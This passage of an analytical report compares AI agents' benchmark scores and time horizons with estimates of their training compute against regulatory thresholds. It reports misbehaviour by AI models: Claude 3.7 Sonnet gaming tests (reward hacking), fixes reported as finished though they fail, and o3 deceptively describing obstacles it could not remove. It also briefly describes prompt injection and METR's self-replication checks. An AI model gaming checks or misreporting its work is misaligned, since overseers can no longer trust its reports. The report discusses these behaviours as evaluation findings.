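The fall in the first row amounts to three tasks out of 24, so it is probably noise. The results for office programs and for tasks that span several programs are more informative, because much paid office work resembles these tasks, and the model failed them more than four times out of five even with the extra steps. People found the tasks that span several programs no harder than the rest, but the model had to follow a plan from one program to the next, and any mistake could ruin the result.

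The agent saw the screen as a series of still pictures, so it could miss a notification that appeared and vanished between two of them. It also had difficulty scrolling, dragging and zooming. While Anthropic's staff were recording demonstrations for the launch, it clicked the wrong thing and stopped a long screen recording, losing all the footage. In another demonstration, it stopped working on a coding task and started looking through photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

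Willison's first trials went better than these scores might suggest. The agent compiled and ran a small C program, installed a video tool and its missing packages, and queried the database behind his blog, but it filled in a Sudoku with the wrong numbers. Most of these were jobs a programmer would do by typing commands, which fits the relatively high score for operating system tasks.

The agent was also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or document and the agent follows them as though its user had written them. Anthropic advised developers to run the agent on a separate virtual machine, keep it away from sensitive data and have a person supervise sensitive tasks. In October 2024, computer use was still a prototype that could save work but was some way from being usable without supervision. Several companies, including Replit and DoorDash, were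 trying it on tasks of dozens or even hundreds of steps, though Anthropic did not report how often these attempts succeeded.

The executive order was still in force at the time, but it would not have covered a model of this size. Anthropic voluntarily gave the American and British governments' AI safety institutes access to the upgraded model, the first widely available computer-use agent, before its release. METR also assessed the model.

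### Software repair in October 2024

The upgrade made a bigger practical difference in coding. On SWE-bench Verified, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.4% of the 500 problems and the upgraded version solved 49.0%. The previous best result on the leaderboard was about 45%.

The model needed only a simple scaffold, in which Anthropic gave it a short prompt with a suggested approach, a tool for running commands, and a tool for viewing and editing files. The model then chose each step until it ended the run or filled its 200,000-token context, the most text it can take in at once. In one typical 12-step run, it looked through the repository, wrote a script that reproduced the bug, changed the source code, and reran the script to check the fix. Other runs took more than a hundred steps.

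Anthropic's engineers put much of their effort into making the tools hard to misuse. For example, the model sometimes lost track of which folder it was in, so they made the editing tool accept only full file paths. To change a passage, the model had to quote the old text exactly, and the edit failed if that text appeared more than once in the file. The model still had to find the bug and plan the repair itself, so the 49% score mostly reflects the model's own ability.

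The extra 16 points probably came from post-training. Both versions have the same knowledge cutoff, April 2024, after which they know little about the world. A new pretraining run in the summer of 2024 would probably have included newer text. The two versions also had the same price and speed, as expected if they have the same number of parameters. Anthropic has not confirmed that the upgrade started from the same pretrained model, but that is the simplest explanation.

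If so, the upgrade added little to the total. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending only a small amount on the new reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, and that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. At $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation, $1 million buys about 7 × 10^23 operations, or 2% of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole model. Even if Anthropic spent $10 million on the October upgrade, the total would have risen from 3.6 × 10^25 to 4.3 × 10^25, still less than half the threshold.

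A smaller Anthropic model also outscored a larger one. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smaller model Anthropic announced the same day, scored 40.6%, while Claude 3 Opus, the company's largest model from earlier that year, scored 22.2%. Epoch AI estimates Opus's training compute at 1.6 × 10^25 and does not list Haiku among the models above 10^25. By late 2024, then, a model trained with less than a tenth of the threshold could probably repair two in five of these bugs.

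The model could not see the tests used to grade its work, and it often submitted a fix that failed them as though it were finished. Some of these fixes patched a symptom when the code needed a deeper change. Others solved the problem in a way the tests did not accept, so it was less fair to count them as failures. Programmers could not tell from the agent's own report whether a bug was gone, and had to check. The model was also wastefully persistent, and some successful runs took hundreds of turns.

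The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet did less well when it had to deal with people. On TAU-bench, which tests a model as a customer service agent for simulated customers, it correctly handled 69.2% of the retail cases and 46.0% of the harder airline cases.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 10^26 question

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025. The main addition was extended thinking, a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train the model to do this. Users could turn the mode on or off and limit how many tokens it used.

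Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, though future models would be much bigger. Mollick had early access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 3, and had introduced both as the first of a generation trained with more than 10^26 operations. He corrected the post after Anthropic contacted him. Mollick is an experienced observer, and he had evidently found the model capable enough to place it above the threshold.

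Epoch AI used the cost to estimate training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, with a central estimate of 3.4 × 10^25. The top of that range is at the threshold, and according to Anthropic's statement, training did not exceed it. The statement is second-hand, however. TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s latest flagship AI might not have been incredibly costly to train* attributes it to the company's public relations staff and notes that Anthropic had not replied to a request for confirmation by publication. Still, Anthropic had little apparent reason to misstate the compute, because the executive order had been revoked and SB 1047 vetoed, so no American reporting duty then depended on it.

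It is unclear what the "few tens of millions" covers. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* gives a knowledge cutoff of October 2024, six months later than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so Anthropic must have trained the model on a good deal of new text. It may have started from scratch, or it may have continued training the earlier model and counted only the additional cost. In the second case, the two estimates should be added, as SB 53 now requires for a model built on another. The total would be 7.0 × 10^25, which is below the threshold but uncomfortably close to it given the errors in both figures.

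The system card also lists internally generated data among the training material. It does not specify which models, if any, produced that data, and Amodei's assurance about larger models concerned only Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The claim that Anthropic could have made the model without a larger model is therefore a little weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet than for its predecessor.

### Claude Code and the scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

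On the same day, Anthropic launched Claude Code, its first coding agent, as a limited research preview. It runs in a terminal, a text window for typing commands. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent searches and reads the code, edits files, writes and runs tests, and can upload the result to GitHub, a site where many projects keep their code. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* reports that in early testing the agent finished, in a single pass, tasks that would normally take a person 45 minutes or more. The announcement gives no count of the tasks it failed. Anthropic's engineers were using it in their own work to debug and reorganise large bodies of code.

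Published scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified differ depending on the scaffold and, probably, the number of problems counted. Towards AI's *TAI #141* gives 62.3% without extended thinking, and 70.3% with a special scaffold on a subset of the problems. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, a compilation of Anthropic's figures, gives 63.7% without the special scaffold. The two lower scores are probably the same result, because Anthropic's score covered only 489 of the 500 problems, and 63.7% of 489 is about 62.3% of 500. Out of all 500 problems, the 70.3% would become about 69%.

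Anthropic's customer page *The best AI for developers* gives only Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 70.3% score on SWE-bench Verified. The model's 62.3% score is better for comparing models because it was achieved without the special scaffold and counts every problem. It is 13 points above the score of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, scored 48.9%.

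METR (2026), an evaluator outside Anthropic, re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models in January 2026, after enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228. Its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 60 minutes, with a 95% range of 32 to 106, compared with 56 minutes on the older tasks. METR corrected a calculation error that March, and the estimate is still about an hour. On the new tasks, the time horizon is about 11 minutes for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 20 for the October version.

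Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a time horizon of about an hour at 50% reliability, but only about 10 minutes at 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the test tasks are also cleaner than most real work. Each has a full description and a result that a program can score, and the people whose completion times set the task lengths had no background knowledge of the project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, since somebody who knew the code would be faster.

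The estimate also rests on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours. This mainly affects the estimates for later models, but it also left METR with little evidence of where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate declined above an hour. The range of 32 to 106 minutes is a fair summary of what is known.

The Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card has a section on the model's "excessive focus on passing tests" when coding. Anthropic treats this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the task was meant to achieve. For instance, a coding agent might write code that returns the answers the tests expect without solving the underlying problem. Reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic tests could easily encourage this. This behavior makes the benchmark scores somewhat less reassuring,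 as does METR's later study of project maintainers.

Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training compute was probably about a third of the threshold, and placed it at Level 2 of the company's safety scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at the same level, so the new model needed no stronger safeguards. But the tests showed improvement in every area of risk examined, and the model gave some help to people attempting tasks used as proxies for work on dangerous weapons. Anthropic concluded from these tests that there was a substantial probability its next model would need Level 3 safeguards.

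### Claude Sonnet 4 and later models

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, alongside the larger Claude Opus 4, which may have crossed 10^26. Epoch AI estimates Sonnet 4's training compute at 5.0 × 10^25 but labels the figure speculative, since it is based only on the idea that Anthropic may have scaled the model up from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No executive has mentioned a cost, and the model would reach the threshold if the estimate were too low by just a factor of two.

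The table lists Epoch AI's compute estimates and METR's time horizons for the models. The horizon for Sonnet 4 comes from the older set of tasks because METR has not re-estimated it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon on that set was 56 minutes.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | SWE-bench Verified | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 22.2% | 4 minutes |
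| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 33.4% | 11 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 2024 | No separate estimate | 49.0% | 20 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 62.3% | 60 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 5.0 × 10^25 (speculative) | 72.7% | 75 minutes (older tasks) |

Sonnet 4 was clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at repairing software, but METR's range for its time horizon, 38 to 132 minutes, overlaps heavily with the earlier model's. Its training compute is also the least certain, so it adds little evidence that capable agents were trained below 10^26 operations, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the better example.

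Between the June 2024 and February 2025 models, the share of software problems solved nearly doubled and the time horizon grew more than fivefold, but Anthropic described the cost of both models in almost the same words. This doesn't prove that compute stayed flat, because "a few tens of millions" could cover a doubling of compute, and chips may have become cheaper to rent in the meantime. But a regulator watching only for runs above 10^26 would have detected no change between a model mostly used for chat and short pieces of code and one that Anthropic's engineers were handing whole tasks.

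Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are weak agents by the standards of late 2026. Keenable's compilation lists SWE-bench Verified scores of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 81.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, about as high as scores can usefully go on a benchmark with so many faulty problems. METR puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 320 minutes, more than five times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, probably has a horizon of at least 16 hours, but METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring longer horizons.

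Computer use has improved even more. VibeCodeHQ, a site for programmers, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.5% on OSWorld in February 2026, equal to the human baseline and up from 14.9% sixteen months earlier. These scores may be an imperfect measure of computer use, because an agent may be able to do some of the tasks with a script and hardly touch the screen, as noted in the discussion of Epoch AI's *OSWorld*. These later results also can't be assumed to come from models below the threshold, because Anthropic had told Mollick that its future models would be much bigger, and it has not said how much compute went into them.

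## OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and OpenAI released o3 in April and GPT-5 in August. All three are reasoning models and were among the strongest agents of the year. Neither company has published a parameter count, token count, chip-hours or training cost for any of them, so the evidence about their training compute is weaker than for the Claude models. It suggests o3 was trained below 10^26, but doesn't settle whether GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were.

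### o1 and o3

OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and the full version that December, when it also previewed o3. Epoch AI's benchmark method suits neither model. A model might score 50% on a mathematics test when it answers at once and 75% when it first writes several thousand tokens of reasoning. Its training compute is the same in both cases, but a curve fitted to models that answer at once would give a much higher estimate of that compute from the second score.

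Epoch AI gives no training compute figure for o1 or o3, but lists both as "speculative" entries above 10^25 FLOP. It reasons that OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, whose training compute it estimates at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and that the company had enough hardware for runs of that size. This suggests a minimum for the two models' training compute but no maximum.

Adding up the stages of training gives a rough maximum for compute. In an analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o used 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 10% chance of a value beyond either end. It assumed that training o1 and the December preview of o3 added between 1% and 30% to the base model's compute. Combining the top of both ranges gives 6.5 × 10^25. The o3 that OpenAI released in April may have had more reinforcement learning than the preview. But if its base model used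 5 × 10^25, the later training would have had to use as much again to reach 10^26.

A footnote in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) leads to a similar number. It observes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, and it names o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples. With GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25, the limit for o3 is:

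3 × (2.1 × 10^25) = 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 63% of the threshold. However, the footnote is imprecise, because it says that Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large Meta model, exceeded three times GPT-4's compute, while Epoch AI's own list puts Behemoth at 5.2 × 10^25, about 2.5 times GPT-4. And if GPT-4's true compute were 60% higher than the estimate, three times GPT-4 would reach 10^26. Both limits for o3 also come from the same organisation, so they do not independently confirm each other. Still, o3 was probably below the threshold, since several estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction for it to have crossed.

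On METR's enlarged task set, the first version of GPT-4 has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and o3 has one of 121 minutes, with a 95% range of 74 to 201. That is about a 35-fold increase, while training compute grew less than threefold if the footnote is right.

Alongside o3, OpenAI released a smaller model, o4-mini, which Epoch AI thinks was probably trained with less than 10^25 operations, given its size. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists SWE-bench Verified scores of 68.1% for o4-mini and 69.1% for o3, a gap too small to mean much. If Epoch AI is right, OpenAI trained one of the best bug-fixing models of early 2025 with less than a tenth of the threshold. But developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, a technique called distillation, and OpenAI has not said whether it did so here. If it did, a compute cap that blocked the larger model might also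 have blocked o4-mini.

### Epoch's argument about GPT-5

GPT-5 is a group of models. In ChatGPT, a router sends easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a reasoning model, and each model has a smaller version. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the fast model as the successor to GPT-4o and the reasoning model as the successor to o3. The agent scores belong to the reasoning model, so a compute figure for "GPT-5" has to specify which model it covers. The card's training section describes the data sources and the use of reinforcement learning but gives no compute figure.

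OpenAI previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number version of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining alone if OpenAI had continued that pattern, but it did not. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

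Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning techniques then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Because post-training took only about 1% of the total, tripling it would add about 2%, whereas tripling pretraining would nearly triple the total. Developers therefore had a strong reason to put their next increase in compute into post-training.

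Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training lets a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a developer who previously spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could spend $20 million and $2 million instead, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. These figures are illustrative and are not an estimate of what GPT-5 cost. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

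OpenAI could in principle have produced a stronger model by applying the same techniques to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time and the experimental compute. Reinforcement learning needs many trial runs, which take longer with a larger model. It also needs a large supply of good practice tasks, which people have to design. Anthropic was ahead in coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster. On this account, a competitor's model trained below the threshold helped push OpenAI towards a smaller model.

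This explanation is plausible, but it relies on OpenAI's incentives and general trends in research. It includes no parameter count or record of the hardware OpenAI used for GPT-5. Even if GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, it could still have crossed the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, but its separate estimate of the cluster and the length of the run implies more than 10^26.

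The tenfold saving assumes that post-training stays small, so it doesn't settle the question either. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that began at 1% of pretraining compute would equal pretraining after eight months, and GPT-5 came out eleven months after the preview of o1. OpenAI may not have scaled it that fast, and Epoch AI expects such growth to run out soon, but a small base model no longer guarantees a small total. SB 53 would count both stages, so a base model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would reach 10^26 after an equal amount of reinforcement learning.

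A model with a modest number of parameters could still have been trained above the threshold. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, a model with 200 billion active parameters takes 2.4 × 10^25 operations to train on 20 trillion tokens, but 1.2 × 10^26 on 100 trillion. Developers have a commercial reason to train on more tokens, since a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one.

GPT-5's training compute may well have been below 10^26 operations. Any more precise figure is a guess unless its source gives the model's parameter and token counts, its chip-hours or its training cost, and OpenAI has published none of these.

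### Operator, Codex and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI began selling computer use three months after Anthropic did. On January 23, 2025, it released Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on websites, to US subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model behind Operator, which combined GPT-4o's ability to read images with reasoning learned through reinforcement learning. The model scored 38.1% on OSWorld, above the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 22.0% but about half the human score. On WebArena, which uses working copies of shops, forums and other sites, it scored 58.1%, compared with 78.2% for people.

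Operator is one of the easier OpenAI agents to compare with the threshold because the company named its base model, GPT-4o. Epoch AI assumed that training later versions of GPT-4o, including Operator, added between 1% and 100% to the base model's compute. Doubling the central estimate for GPT-4o of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP gives 7.6 × 10^25. The total would reach 10^26 only if GPT-4o's compute was at the top of its estimated range and the additional training doubled it.

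OpenAI also published results from ten attempts at each of several everyday tasks. The agent created a shopping list in a to-do program every time, but found a suitable townhouse on a property site three times. It found a concert hall to rent in eight attempts when the instructions included hints about the website, and in three without them. It asked for confirmation before placing an order and refused to make bank transfers. OpenAI did not expect the agent to be reliable in all situations.

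OpenAI released Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, alongside o3 in April 2025. In May it released Codex, a cloud version that ran on a version of o3. When GPT-5 launched on August 7, it became the default model in Codex CLI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT agent in July as the successor to Operator, which it shut down on August 31 according to Wikipedia's *OpenAI Operator*.

ChatGPT agent outscored GPT-5 on some of OpenAI's own tests, including SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance software jobs. It was also the first product OpenAI treated as highly capable in biology and chemistry, which triggered extra safeguards. OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In both cases, OpenAI based the decision on its assessment of capability, not on a compute threshold.

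GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, nearly six points above o3. If the 23 problems that OpenAI left out count as failures, the scores fall to 71.5% and 65.9%. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 needed 45% fewer tool calls than o3. On a benchmark that simulates a telecoms help desk, where the agent has to guide a customer who can also change settings, GPT-5 succeeded 96.7% of the time and o3 58.2%. On the airline version, o3 was slightly ahead, 64.8% to 62.6%.

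GPT-5 was also more honest than o3 about failure. OpenAI gave both models coding tasks with an obstacle they could not remove, such as a missing network connection. Its graders classed 47% of o3's responses and 17% of GPT-5's as deceptive. On a separate test of 20 problems that had each held up OpenAI's own teams for more than a day, GPT-5 scored 2%, the highest of any model OpenAI tested.

At GPT-5's release, METR estimated its time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a range of 65 minutes to four and a half hours, compared with an hour and a half for o3. After improving and enlarging its task set, METR raised the estimate to 3 hours 34 minutes, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5* now gives it as 3 hours 23 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

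Epoch AI calculated from the older tasks that GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, and that GPT-4's was 36 times GPT-3's. OpenAI used more than 60 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as GPT-3. If it used exactly 10^26 operations to train GPT-5, that would be less than five times as much as for GPT-4. The old relationship between training compute and agent ability had therefore probably changed, whichever side of the threshold GPT-5 was on.

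OpenAI added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to its Codex line in November 2025. METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes on the older tasks, compared with 2 hours 18 minutes for GPT-5, and judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the hardest of the three to place relative to the threshold. Epoch AI speculatively lists it above 10^25 because Google probably built it on a model at least as capable as Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.6 × 10^25) and had ample hardware. According to *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*, Google described the base model as "significantly enhanced" and the post-training as improved, but gave no details. Epoch AI's remark about three times GPT-4 covers "most" leading models and does not name Gemini 2.5 Pro.

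Google had also been closer to the threshold than OpenAI in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced that December, was trained with 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Google would have needed only to double that over the next 15 months to reach 10^26. It may instead have trained a smaller model more efficiently, as OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have done, but the public evidence does not show which.

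Gemini 2.5 Pro's coding scores vary with the setup. Google's launch announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, gives 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified with a "custom agent setup". A later table in Google DeepMind's *Hands-on with Gemini 2.5* gives 59.6% for a single attempt and 67.2% for multiple attempts. Epoch AI reports 58% for the June version and 74% for GPT-5. The same Epoch AI page gives Gemini a time horizon of about 39 minutes, compared with an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini was strong at answering questions and writing short pieces of code, but weaker than o3 or GPT-5 as an agent on long tasks.

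Google added computer use later, releasing a specialised model built on Gemini 2.5 Pro on October 7, 2025. Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) explains that the company designed it mainly for web browsers and had not yet optimised it for controlling a desktop, so its results are hard to compare with Operator's OSWorld score. Google's teams were already using it to test software interfaces.

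VentureBeat reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model completed 65.7% of tasks on Online-Mind2Web, a browser benchmark, against 61.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 44.3% for OpenAI's agent. On WebVoyager, which uses live websites, the three scored 79.9%, 69.4% and 61.0%, respectively. OpenAI had reported 87% on WebVoyager for Operator's model in January. Websites change, and the two tests may have used different setups or versions of OpenAI's agent, so a difference of a few points on such a benchmark means little.

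### What a regulator could have known at release

GPT-5 came out between the revocation of the executive order and the signing of SB 53, so no American rule based on 10^26 required OpenAI to say whether the model had exceeded that threshold. A regulator relying on public information would have had to place these models roughly as follows. The time horizons are METR's later estimates, and the last column also uses analysis that Epoch AI published seven weeks after GPT-5's release.

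| Model | Released | SWE-bench Verified | Time horizon | Evidence on training compute | Relative to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 63.8% (custom setup) | 39 minutes | Probably above 10^25 | Unknown |
| o3 | April 2025 | 69.1% | About 2 hours | Less than three times GPT-4 | Probably below |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 74.9% | About 3.4 hours | Less than GPT-4.5 | Uncertain, possibly below |

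Prices help only slightly in estimating how much compute was used to train these models. OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5, the same as Google charged for Gemini 2.5 Pro with shorter prompts. A low price suggests few active parameters, because these largely determine the cost of running a model. But the price also depends on the developer's profit margin, and it can't be used to work out how many tokens the model was trained on.

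A regulator also could not have ruled out a larger run on the grounds that OpenAI lacked the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, enough for about 36 runs of 10^26 operations at $139 million each. Most of the money evidently went to experiments and other work that does not count toward a threshold for individual models.

A regulator could have learned much more about what GPT-5 could do. METR tested the reasoning model for three weeks and concluded that it was unlikely to replicate itself outside human control or to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. OpenAI gave METR confidential background information, including an assurance that the model's abilities fitted the trend in "effective training compute". That measure counts better algorithms as extra hardware, so the published assurance does not establish how many operations the training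 used.

METR's findings in the system card come with a warning that if METR had found a serious danger, the best time to act would have passed before it got access, because OpenAI could use the model internally, and thieves could steal it, before release. METR was also not fully independent. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Thresholds appeal to regulators because training compute can be known in advance, but for these models only the developers had that knowledge. Outsiders could measure the agents' abilities around the time of release, but months later they were still inferring the compute from prices, rivals and research trends. OpenAI and Google could have said whether each model used more than 10^26 operations, as Anthropic did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without revealing a parameter count or a cost.

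## Open-weight coding agents trained with less than 10^25 operations

Developers of open-weight models often publish the number of active parameters (N) and training tokens (D), from which training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND. Between December 2024 and July 2025, the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI released large open-weight models and stated both numbers. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and stated its parameters and chip-hours. All these models were very probably trained with less compute than the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations. By July 2025, the best of them scored slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified.

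### Training compute from published figures

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The formula gives:

C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Training DeepSeek's model took a thirtieth of the 10^26 operations that define the threshold. Anyone can download the model and count its parameters, but the token count is DeepSeek's own figure. The true count would have to be about thirty times higher for the model to reach the threshold, because a model with 37 billion active parameters reaches 10^26 operations only after about 450 trillion tokens.

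The hardware figures are consistent with the compute estimate. DeepSeek reports 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. If pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, each chip sustained about 340 trillion operations per second, or 35% of its top 16-bit speed and 17% of its top 8-bit speed. Even at full 8-bit speed for all the reported hours, the chips would have performed only 2 × 10^25 operations. The widely cited cost of $5.6 million is based on these hours at $2 each. It excludes earlier research and experiments, which a threshold applied to one model at a time also excludes.

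Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with more than a trillion parameters, of which 32.6 billion are active, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. This works out to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Zhipu's *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 23 trillion training tokens, or 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek made R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, by applying reinforcement learning to the V3 base model, so its total includes the compute for both. The settings in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) give a rough upper limit on the reinforcement learning compute for R1-Zero, an experimental version trained from the same base by reinforcement learning alone. The run had 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each. If every answer had reached the length limit, the model would have written about 210 billion tokens. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, learning from it takes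 six, and comparing it with a reference copy of the model takes another two. The total is at most 8 × 10^22 operations, or 2.4% of the compute used to pretrain V3. R1 went through several more stages, but *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a cap of 10^24 operations, puts R1 at about 4 × 10^24, which leaves ample room for those stages.

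The figure for gpt-oss-120b is the least certain. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 5.1 billion active parameters and 2.1 million H100-hours of training, but describes the training text only as "trillions of tokens". At the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, those hours yield 3.0 × 10^24 operations, while MIRI estimates about 5 × 10^24. Both figures may be too high. With so few active parameters, 3.0 × 10^24 operations would require nearly 100 trillion tokens, several times what the Chinese developers used. If OpenAI used 20 trillion, the total was about 6 × 10^23 and the chips ran at only 8% of their top speed. The run is still unlikely to have passed 10^25, because OpenAI would have had to train in 8-bit arithmetic at more than two-thirds of the chips' top speed, well above the usual 30 to 50%.

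| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | How far below 10^26 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 30 times | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 4 × 10^24 | 25 times | 49.2% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 33 times | 65.8% |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 23 times | 64.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Up to about 5 × 10^24 | At least 20 times | 62.4% |

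The scores are the developers' own, and they come from different scaffolds. For the two DeepSeek models this matters a great deal.

### DeepSeek's models could repair code but were poor agents

DeepSeek tested V3 with Agentless, a scaffold with a fixed procedure for finding the faulty code and writing a fix. The model does not choose its own next step, so the score measures bug repair and is weak evidence of how well V3 works as an agent. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 solved 42.0% of the problems, compared with 50.8% for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 38.8% for GPT-4o and 24.5% for Llama 3.1 405B.

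Llama 3.1 405B used more than eleven times as much training compute as V3, so a regulator counting operations in December 2024 would have wrongly ranked it as the more capable model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) credits three design changes for much of V3's efficiency: a more compact form of attention (the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones), a better way of dividing the model into experts, and training it to predict more than one token ahead.

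R1 scored 49.2%, about the same as the 49.0% that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored in Anthropic's own test three months earlier. But DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and that it was not a huge improvement on V3 at software engineering. The company had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because the time needed to check each attempt slowed the whole process. R1-Zero, despite its gains in mathematics, scored 43.2%, about one point above V3.

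*Assembly of Experts* (2025) reports that DeepSeek released an updated V3 in March 2025. Moonshot later tested this version both with a fixed procedure and with free use of a command line and a file editor. Comparing the results separates the model's skill at writing a fix from its skill at working as an agent.

| Model | Fixed procedure | Free use of tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.2% | 72.7% (Anthropic's figure) |
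| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | 36.6% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39.4% | 34.4% |

Tools added 14 points to K2's score but only two to V3's, and they lowered the score of Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Moonshot had an interest in making its rivals look weak and may have put less effort into their prompts, but the pattern fits DeepSeek's own account of what its models lacked. V3 and R1 are good evidence that a model trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations can write correct fixes, but not that it can work as an agent.

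### How Moonshot trained Kimi K2 to use tools

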